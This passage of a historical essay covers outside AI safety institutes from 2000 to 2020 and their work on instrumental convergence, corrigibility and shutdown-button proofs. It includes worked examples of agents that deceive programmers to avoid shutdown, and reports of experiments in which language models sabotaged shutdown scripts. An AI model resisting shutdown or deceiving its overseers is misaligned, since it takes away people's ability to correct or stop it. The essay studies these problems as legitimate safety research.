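# Setting AI safety norms from outside the laboratories, 2000–2020

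## The outsiders, the years, and the claim being tested

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Part of the work is technical, and part is persuading the organisations that build AI to adopt practices such as testing a system before releasing it or holding back a discovery that others could misuse. A norm here is a shared expectation about how AI developers ought to behave, whether or not a law backs it. Between 2000 and 2020, many of the people who proposed such norms built no leading AI systems themselves. They worked at small research institutes and charities, or gave money to them, and relied on argument, meetings and grants.

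A different idea of how to set norms has since gained ground, which is that anyone who wants AI developers to be careful has to become one and build systems at or near the best of their time. The company most closely associated with this idea is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded in 2021 by former researchers at the AI company OpenAI. If the idea is right, the earlier institutes were bound to achieve little.

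### The case for building

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It starts from the claim that researchers make fast progress only in close contact with what they study, which in AI means training and testing systems. It then gives several reasons why small systems are not enough. Some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training, and debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. A footnote adds that renting access to somebody else's model is not enough either,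 because developers need their own models to study a model's inner workings and experiment on its training.

All of this concerns research. The step from research to norms comes from what Anthropic's leaders call a "race to the top". In TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argues that the way his company competes in the market can start such a race over safety. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he gave the example of the company's policy of tying more capable models to stronger safeguards. He said the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months, though he allowed that the influence sometimes ran the other way.

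Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, divides the founding thesis into two halves. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful people build it, so careful people should be at the frontier. The second is that once there, they will raise their rivals' standards by competing on safety. Combined with the argument about research, this gives the strongest version of the claim, which is that outsiders do not know enough to write good norms and cannot make developers follow them.

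Anthropic has not claimed in print that only frontier companies can set safety norms. It holds that safety research needs frontier models and that a frontier company can set an example, but neither view implies that outsiders cannot set one too. It also concedes that research done for the sake of safety may speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The stronger claim matters because, if outsiders can set norms just as well, one of the main justifications for taking that risk is gone.

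There is also some doubt about how far a race to the top would go. *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition brings some improvements, because customers complain about unreliable models and companies hurry to fix them. But customers only complain about problems they have noticed, so they won't complain about a danger that has not yet appeared in any product.

### The case for outsiders

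The history of war offers some support for the opposing view, because people without armies have several times changed how armies behave. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) trace the rule that soldiers must spare the wounded and medical staff to Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured doctors and supplies as spoils. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. Some 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had accepted the treaty that December, although the United States refused.

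Petrova studied the mine ban and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, both of which the United States, Russia and China opposed. She argues that a new norm can take off because great powers oppose it, not merely despite their opposition.

These cases help the AI outsiders less than they first seem to. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" when a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, and they think France and Britain, both producers of mines, may have helped to tip the balance when they came to support the ban in mid-1997. But a mine ban spares a great many people even if some states stay out. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and if the danger is a single badly built system, one developer who stays out can undo the restraint of all the others. The outsiders therefore had to win over nearly every developer, which is hard but different from becoming developers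 themselves.

The subject matter also made their task harder. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well, particularly when the causal chain leading to the injury is short. Campaigners against land mines used graphic images of the injured. In 2005, the outsiders had no such images to use, because superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, had not injured anyone.

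Most of this literature is also about governments. One exception, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from the political scientist Paul Wapner, is closer to the case of AI. Environmental activists lobbied polluting companies directly, for instance over McDonald's clamshell sandwich boxes.

### Four organisations without models

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It later specialised in theoretical research on making very advanced AI safe. It had donors but did not have a leading AI system or customers, and it had no authority over anyone who did.

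The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation, including human extinction. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its first years, and they felt obliged to spend part of their time on papers that ordinary academics would recognise. FHI's standing came from its ideas and its affiliation with Oxford. It lost that affiliation when the university's philosophy faculty stopped renewing contracts, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

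The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University works on several threats to human survival, including AI. Sandberg describes it as in many ways a sibling of FHI and dates its start to 2012, while Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to 2013. CSER could advise companies and governments but not bind them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a charity that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It organised two influential meetings, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017. It also gave out grants, including $1.8 million to FHI's researchers in the first round. The grants could fund safety research, but they gave FLI no power to stop a company from releasing a product.

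MIRI counts as an outsider because it never came near the frontier, but the label fits awkwardly because it set out to build advanced AI itself. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its official purpose from 2000 to 2006 as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean a system that acts on the whole for humanity's benefit. In 2001 the institute began work on a programming language for the job, called Flare, which it cancelled in 2003. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) finds it unclear exactly when the institute turned from building advanced AI to worrying about its safety. The idea that careful people should build the machine themselves therefore goes back to the first of these organisations.

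### Five stages of a norm

Whether outsiders "set" a norm depends on how much the word has to cover. A norm can reach any of five stages.

1. **Stated.** Somebody puts the expectation into words. MIRI did so in June 2001, when it published guidelines on Friendly AI for other researchers.
2. **Endorsed.** People beyond the proposer publicly agree, as AI researchers did when they signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017.
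3. **Written into a developer's own commitments.** In March 2023 Anthropic announced that it planned to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September.
4. **Followed when it is costly.** Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, put safety research ahead of a public release. It began to deploy Claude later, when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The company is the only witness to its motives here, so the example is a weak one.
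5. **Enforced by someone who can penalise a breach.** Arms control supplies a clearer case than AI does. After the Gulf War nearly every state joined in sanctions on Iraq, and inspectors went in to check that it complied with the rules on chemical and biological weapons.

A norm can also weaken. Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a third version in February 2026. According to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that the company no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a voluntary framework, so no outside body was ready to penalise the change.

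The scale adapts the "life cycle" of norms that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed for international politics. In their account, a norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs" such as Dunant persuade some states to adopt it. Once about a third of states have adopted it, the norm tends to reach a tipping point. More states then adopt it quickly in a "cascade", under pressure from their peers and out of concern for their reputation. The last stage is internalisation, when people follow the norm without thinking and no longer debate it in public, as has happened with women's right to vote in most places.

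"Stated" and "endorsed" are the two parts of the emergence phase. "Written into a developer's own commitments" corresponds to adoption by a state, and a cascade is one developer after another taking this step. The tipping point has no useful counterpart, because a third of the frontier developers might be two companies.

The last two stages depart further from the original. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the existence of a norm from compliance with it. When the United States explained at length why it still needed mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised the norm it was declining to follow. Developers can also endorse a principle and ignore it, so a stage for costly compliance is needed to separate words from conduct. Enforcement is last on the scale because it is the hardest thing for an outsider to obtain, though it need not come last in time. In the life cycle, censure and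 sanctions already operate during the cascade. The scale omits internalisation because two decades are too short a time to look for it. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over its first twenty states, and then about 48 more adopted it within twenty years. An AI norm that had got no further than endorsement by 2020 may therefore have been slow rather than a failure.

### Which years count

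A safety-minded builder is a frontier developer whose founders or leaders gave the danger of advanced AI as a reason for building it themselves. On a strict reading, the period before any such builder existed ended in 2010 with the founding of DeepMind, a London company whose founders included people with that worry. On a looser reading, the period lasted until the founding of Anthropic in 2021, which means it includes the early years of DeepMind and of OpenAI, founded in 2015.

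The strict window is clean but contains almost nothing to study. Of the four outside bodies, only MIRI and FHI existed, and Sandberg dates FHI's turn towards AI as a main research topic to around January 2011, the very end of the window. Outsiders also had hardly anyone to persuade. Burden et al. date the revolution in deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, to 2012. Outsiders could state a norm in those years, and perhaps get it endorsed, but the later stages require a developer with something dangerous to restrain. If no developer had adopted a safety norm by 2010, that could mean that outsiders are powerless or that they had come early, and evidence from inside the window can't settle which.

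The loose window includes developers, commitments and real money, but it makes causes harder to identify. When DeepMind or OpenAI took up a norm, an outsider may have persuaded the founders, or they may have believed in it already. These explanations overlap, because outsiders had been talking to founders from early on. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk at FHI's conference on AI in January 2011, where an early manuscript of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was circulating among the participants. Developers whose founders had no such safety concerns, such as Facebook, are therefore better test cases. If one of them accepted an outsider's norm and gave something up to follow it, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that norm-setting requires building.

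Some of Anthropic's apparent advantage over the outsiders who worked before 2021 may come from its timing rather than from building AI itself. Amodei has written that it was hard to convince most policymakers and companies of anything but a laissez-faire attitude while AI's radical effects were not yet present. The outsiders faced that difficulty throughout both windows. Anthropic published its scaling policy less than a year after OpenAI's ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and two months before governments met in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety. Rivals then published similar policies, but Dubach points out that shared pressure from regulators could explain the resemblance as well as Anthropic's example could.

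The main dates, most of them from the chronology by Timelines Wiki, are these:

- **2000:** Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the institute that becomes MIRI.
- **2005:** Bostrom founds FHI.
- **2008:** FHI holds a conference on global catastrophic risks, with Yudkowsky among the speakers.
- **2010:** DeepMind starts work, and the strict window closes.
- **2012:** CSER starts at Cambridge; deep learning takes off.
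- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; FLI begins.
- **2015:** FLI holds its Puerto Rico conference in January; OpenAI follows in December.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, makes AI safety one of its focus areas.
- **2017:** The Asilomar conference produces the Asilomar AI Principles.
- **2018:** MIRI announces that it will keep its research private by default.
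- **2019:** OpenAI unveils the language model GPT-2 and at first withholds the full version.
- **2021:** Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff start Anthropic, and the loose window closes.

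## How MIRI and FHI defined the problems

Agenda-setting takes fewer resources than any other way for an outsider to influence AI developers. It means defining a problem precisely enough that other people can work on it, which requires a few researchers and no AI system. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers looked for a neglected topic, tried to convince specialists that it deserved study, showed that progress was possible, wrote research agendas, and then hoped to hand the topic on to others. MIRI worked similarly but kept to AI and did much of the mathematics itself.

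A well-defined problem becomes a norm only when someone says what developers should do about it, but that can be a short step. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied how to build an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. They added that a failure to make agents behave this way seemed "sufficient reason to give up on a project". This is a demanding norm, but nobody can hold a developer to it without a definition clear enough to show whether the developer has met it.

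### Two arguments about goals

Most of the work at both institutes rests on two arguments about the goals of intelligent agents. An agent is any system that chooses actions to bring something about. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to a final goal.

FHI's founder, Bostrom, named the first argument the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that a search for good plans can serve any end, so getting better at the search does not favour one end over another. A superintelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

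Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked.

Bostrom answers the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is good and then want it. His first answer comes from David Hume, who thought that a belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom adds that his argument does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Its design might even be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a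 belief or a desire.

A related objection is that some goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent in the relevant sense. Similarly, he argues that an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp objective moral facts.

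These replies succeed partly because Bostrom defines intelligence so narrowly. A critic can accept the thesis and still doubt that the AI systems people build will combine great skill with strange goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophical commentary on his later book, notes that his replies also rely on the possibility of stable final goals that overwhelm everything else. The commentary accepts that an AI could have such goals, which is enough to support a claim about possibility, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

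The second argument is about why a strange goal would matter. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Goal-seeking systems would try to model and improve themselves. They would come to represent their goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score so that the agent can pick the action with the highest expected score. They would then protect this function from alteration, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources.

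Steve Omohundro's favourite illustration is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off, even if nobody programmed it to fear death. The same reasoning applies to resources. His later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), starts from the premise that most goals need physical and computational resources and that having more of them usually leads to better outcomes.

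Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which states that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His version is more cautious than Omohundro's. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that most people file tax returns for instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

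He also lists cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of a utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. Survival is also a less basic goal than it looks, because a software agent that can copy itself may care little about any particular copy as long as something with the same goals carries on.

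MIRI's research guide, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, lists a 2016 paper that formally modelled the argument for the second thesis, on the grounds that earlier versions were intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". A formal model shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and the main assumption is that advanced AI will consist of agents that pursue goals over time. Eric Drexler, who worked at FHI, disputed this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). As Sandberg reports, he argued that in many situations there is little need for an agent with goals, and that companies were more likely to build a range of AI services. The other weak point is the phrase "unless explicitly counteracted", because if the tendencies are easy to counteract, the thesis describes an ordinary engineering task. MIRI spent the next years arguing that counteracting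 them is hard.

Omohundro presented his argument at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis in March 2008 (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that he had expected people to ask how to design safer systems, but some members of his audiences stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him. He says the logic was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. Neither thesis required access to a leading AI system, and it is hard to see how access would have helped anyone think of them in 2008.

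### MIRI's bet on theory

MIRI published its first full research agenda at the end of 2014, a few months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public. The agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), is organised around three questions: how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct the mistakes that the first versions will contain. The paper calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if the system reliably pursues beneficial goals.

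Four of the agenda's six research topics belong to the question about reliability:

- **Realistic world-models.** The standard theory of ideal learning, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, treats the learner as standing outside the world it observes. A real machine is part of the world. It also has to keep track of its goals as its picture of the world changes. If its goal is to make diamonds, and the goal defines diamond by an arrangement of atoms, the machine must still be able to find the diamonds after it has replaced its atomic model with quantum physics.
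- **Decision theory.** Suppose a program plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed and recommends betrayal. But the copy always does what the original does, so the program would do better to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that takes account of logical connections of this kind.
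- **Logical uncertainty.** Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how a machine works also knows what it will do. A real reasoner may know the mechanism and have no time to work out the result.
- **Vingean reflection.** An AI may design a successor more intelligent than itself. It cannot check in advance everything the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It also cannot simply trust a successor that reasons as it does, since results going back to Kurt Gödel show that a formal system which vouches for its own soundness in this way falls into contradiction.

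The remaining two topics are corrigibility and the specification of values. Values are hard to specify even with plenty of examples. A system trained on scenes labelled "good" because they show happy people might conclude that it should build many simple mechanical dolls that look happy.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that allowed immediate progress, had few other researchers working on them, bore on alignment in particular, and were too risky to leave to an AI. The last criterion explains why corrigibility is on the list. A capable AI would have its own reasons to improve its vision, but no reason to repair a goal it already has. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) compares this kind of work to the study of quantum algorithms, which began long before anyone had a large quantum computer.

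The agenda's main bet was that theory should come before application. It starts from an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. If a simple search finds solutions nobody anticipated, a smarter one will find more, and good behaviour in tests will not show that a system is safe in other conditions. People would also need to understand what problem the system solves and why they should expect it to succeed.

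Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate this kind of understanding. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can complete this search, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why a practical chess program should work. MIRI hoped to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. In its research guide, MIRI prefers an equation that defines general intelligence to "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge".

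Deep learning took the opposite approach, producing systems through training without anyone specifying how they should reason. Soares and Fallenstein had written that people might reach superintelligence with methods they did not understand, and that such a system was unlikely to be aligned. The success of deep learning is consistent with their warning, but it left MIRI's mathematics far removed from the systems developers were building.

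### A second agenda and a sceptical funder

MIRI responded to the change with a new research agenda on advanced machine learning. According to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, it planned to pursue this in parallel with its 2014 agenda, which it renamed "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish the two. The new agenda covered how to align systems that resembled the machine learning of the day but were much more capable. Its topics included how a system can recognise that its training data are ambiguous, how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, and how to limit side effects. Jessica Taylor, who led the programme, said in October 2016 that she would find it hard to think about alignment at all without thinking about how feedback trains a learning system.

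At about the same time, the older agenda produced its best-known result, logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It works like a stock market in which a share in each statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Roughly, the probabilities are good if no trader with a practical strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. The MIRI researcher Nate Soares counted this as serious progress on two, perhaps three, of the five open problems he had hoped to advance within five years.

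Open Philanthropy judged the work much less favourably. In September 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 but published strong reservations with the grant. It thought MIRI had made limited progress on its agent foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy could fund. Its technical advisers doubted that logical uncertainty, decision theory or Vingean reflection mattered much for safety. They were also unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to logical induction, though an outside reviewer praised MIRI's work on a proof system that can reason about its own soundness.

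Soares replied the following month that much of the disagreement rested on mathematical intuitions that neither side could state exactly. The clearest example was his dispute with Paul Christiano, one of the advisers. Soares thought it would be very hard to align an AI without a principled theory of how it reasons, and Christiano was more optimistic. Soares also blamed himself for assuming that the two sides shared more concepts than they did. In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support, granting MIRI $3.75 million over three years and citing a machine-learning researcher's very favourable review of logical induction.

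The larger grant is stronger evidence of MIRI's standing as a research group than of its influence on developers. A funder had revised its opinion of the mathematics, but no laboratory had to change its practices. MIRI pointed to signs of wider interest, including a research group under Stuart Russell at Berkeley and a collaboration between FHI and DeepMind. Both had taken up corrigibility, the topic on the agenda that was easiest for an engineer to picture.

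### From a detonator to a shutdown button

That topic began with a scenario in *Utility indifference* (2010), a report by Stuart Armstrong for FHI. A guard sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI whose motives nobody fully understands if it turns against people. This safeguard fails because a clever AI would seize the detonator or the guard before it did anything else. But if the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to spend effort on disabling them, and the guard could still act in time.

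Armstrong's method for producing this indifference does not require anyone to understand the AI's goals. He considers a random event with two outcomes, one of which sets off the explosives. For each possible history up to that event, he compares the utility the AI expects after each outcome and adds the difference to the lower one. If the AI expects 10 when the explosives don't go off and 1 when they do, he adds 9 to the second. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the AI will make the same decisions beforehand whatever the odds of an explosion.

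Armstrong acknowledged the method's limits. The event should be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI cannot change. People probably could not sort possible worlds as the method requires, and letting the AI do it would be dangerous. An AI that rewrites itself might also keep the correction but change other parts of its goals so that the indifference no longer helps. A reference article on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Utility indifference*, credits the report with the first technical proposal on any part of corrigibility. It says that Armstrong "invented the crisp problem" but did not solve it.

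In practice, a person would decide whether to stop the AI, and an AI can influence a person. MIRI took up this harder version of the problem in *Corrigibility*, with Armstrong's help. MIRI announced the paper that October in *New paper* (2014), and Soares presented it at a workshop the following January.

Soares and colleagues require at least four things of a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

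Soares and colleagues first reject two simple ways of making an agent accept correction. The first is to make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it will listen to them. But an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction might listen carefully only to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The second is to penalise deception, but an agent with a reason to deceive would look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

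To make the question small enough for mathematics, they consider only a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It has two utility functions. One, here called N, is the programmers' first and possibly mistaken attempt to describe what they want. The other, S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

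1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents that it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues N.

The obvious combination is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose again that running is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 1, and that there is an even chance that somebody presses the button. The agent expects 5.5. If it can give up 1 to deceive the programmers into never pressing the button, it expects 9, so it will deceive them. Raising the value of shutdown to 20 reverses the problem. The agent then does best by making sure that someone presses the button, and it might deliberately do something harmful to alarm the programmers.

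So the two cases have to be worth the same, and this is where Armstrong's idea comes in. For each first action *a*, Soares and colleagues add a correction to the value of shutdown:

correction(*a*) = expected N if nobody presses, given *a* − expected S if somebody presses, given *a*

With the same numbers, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, so shutdown is worth 1 + 9 = 10. Deception now leaves the agent worse off, because it lowers the value of running to 9 and the correction to 8. The agent then gets 9 whether or not it is shut down, when it could have had 10 by being honest. Soares and colleagues prove that under this rule the agent will not give up any value merely to change the chance that the button is pressed. The agent also shuts down when the button is pressed.

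The correction itself causes the two remaining failures, the first of which concerns the fourth requirement. For example, the agent might be writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines obey the shutdown button, which takes slightly more effort, or leave that feature out. The numbers below are illustrative, but the proof holds for any numbers with the same ordering.

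| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 9.99 | 10 |
| Value if somebody presses, before correction | 1 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 8.99 | 1,010 |
| Value if somebody presses, after correction | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent leaves the button out. If the machines ignore a shutdown, the correction grows to match the harm, however disastrous, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. The agent will sacrifice any amount of safety for a gain of 0.01.

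In the second, stranger failure, the agent behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, because its expected utility always equals the value of the cases in which nobody does. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays untouched only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead plan to do damage whenever things went badly, so that the programmers would press it.

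Soares and colleagues thought that a better treatment of hypothetical reasoning might fix the second failure. The first seemed harder to fix, since it comes from the balancing that makes the method work. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids it but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, and so take bad gambles. They also had no good definition of safe shutdown, since an AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it simply stopped. They called the problem "wide-open".

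Work on the problem has continued. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) adapts Armstrong's 2010 idea to agents whose goals change as they learn, and which might otherwise manipulate the people who teach them. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) considers giving an AI the final goal of being shut down, and argues that there is a way to stop it from manipulating people into pressing the shutdown button. The definition has succeeded in setting an agenda, because people who had no part in the original work can see exactly which requirement a proposal fails.

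### A researcher at a frontier developer joins in

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of FHI, is the clearest case of a developer's employee working on the problem outsiders had posed. Orseau and Armstrong moved the question from ideal agents to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. DeepMind was already using the technique.

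Orseau and Armstrong's example is a robot in a warehouse that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings little reward, and stay indoors even in dry weather. A more capable robot might learn to avoid the person. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not teach it such behavior, so that in the long run it acts as if nobody will interrupt it again.

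Whether an agent has the property depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action partly from what can happen next. Q-learning uses the best action available at the next step, even if the agent did something else, while Sarsa uses the action the agent took. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, and an operator who interrupts forces the agent into one worth 1. Q-learning still uses 10. If the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's estimate drifts towards 5.5, and the agent learns to avoid places where it gets interrupted.

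Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification, provided the agent keeps exploring and the interruptions leave it enough chances to learn. Sarsa needs a small change so that it uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They also showed how to make idealised agents, far more powerful than any real computer could run, safely interruptible.

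These results are solid, but they address a narrower problem. They concern what an agent learns from past interruptions, whereas the agent in *Corrigibility* understands what the button does and plans around it. DeepMind also did not have to give anything up, because one of the two algorithms already had the property and the other needed only a minor repair. The paper does show that someone inside a frontier developer found the question worth working on, and that an FHI researcher could contribute without a frontier system of his own.

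### What developers now write, and what their models do

Ten years later, the outsiders' concerns appear in the documents that set out how AI models should behave. The late 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbid a model to adopt self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating computing power and other resources as goals in themselves. These goals are close to those on Omohundro's list. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object openly but may not use deception or sabotage to resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so the model might have bad values without knowing it. Soares and colleagues had likewise hoped for a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed".

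Corrigibility has reached the third of the five stages, since developers have written it into their own commitments. It is harder to say how much of this is due to MIRI and FHI, because every software company would have wanted its products to stop when told to, even without their work. The idea that a system with a harmless task may come to resist shutdown in order to finish it is more distinctive, and it does go back to Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI.

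The method has changed more than the vocabulary. Soares and colleagues wanted a design that provably never gives the system an incentive to resist. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the behaviour they want in words and train their models towards it. Neither document contains anything like the correction term, which would be difficult to apply because nobody writes down a language model's utility function.

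Experiments suggest that training has not made models reliably accept being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models simple mathematics problems and warned them that a script would soon shut down the computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. In a larger study later that year, Palisade found that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs under certain conditions.

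Unclear instructions may explain the result, although it resembles the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the first experiment and concluded that the prompt had not made clear which instruction took priority. When the prompt specified that shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested complied. Palisade's later study found some resistance even under explicit instructions, so unclear instructions may not account for all of it. The models were solving arithmetic exercises in an artificial setting, so the runs provide little evidence of how the models would behave with more at stake.

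The experiments show how far developers' conduct falls short of the norm as MIRI first stated it. Soares and colleagues thought incorrigible agents were reason enough to abandon a project, but the developers kept selling the models from Palisade's tests. They could fairly answer that a model that sabotages a script in a laboratory threatens no one, and that the 2015 rule was meant for far more autonomous systems. But this means the rule has not yet required them to sacrifice much, and the fourth stage requires a developer to follow a norm even when doing so takes a real sacrifice.

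### MIRI changes its mind about the means

MIRI has judged its own research more harshly than most of its critics have. It started new lines of work in 2017, and from 2018 it kept most of its results private. At the end of 2020 it announced that this newer research had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. The announcement did not cover the 2014 agenda, which a smaller team continued to work on.

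In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now thought it very unlikely that alignment research, its own or anyone else's, would succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it aimed for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It parted with its agent foundations team later that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

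MIRI was judging whether its research would make superintelligence safe. Whether developers adopted its concepts is a much easier test, and by that test agenda-setting worked better than MIRI's verdict suggests. The new strategy also reflects a view about what definitions can do. In 2015 Soares and colleagues left it to builders to give up a project that they could not make corrigible, whereas MIRI now wants governments to stop the builders.

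## How safety became accepted research

By 2014 MIRI and FHI had turned their worries into problems that other people could work on, but few AI researchers in universities or companies wanted to. The researchers' professional society had looked into these worries in 2009 and was largely unworried.

### The panel of 2008–2009

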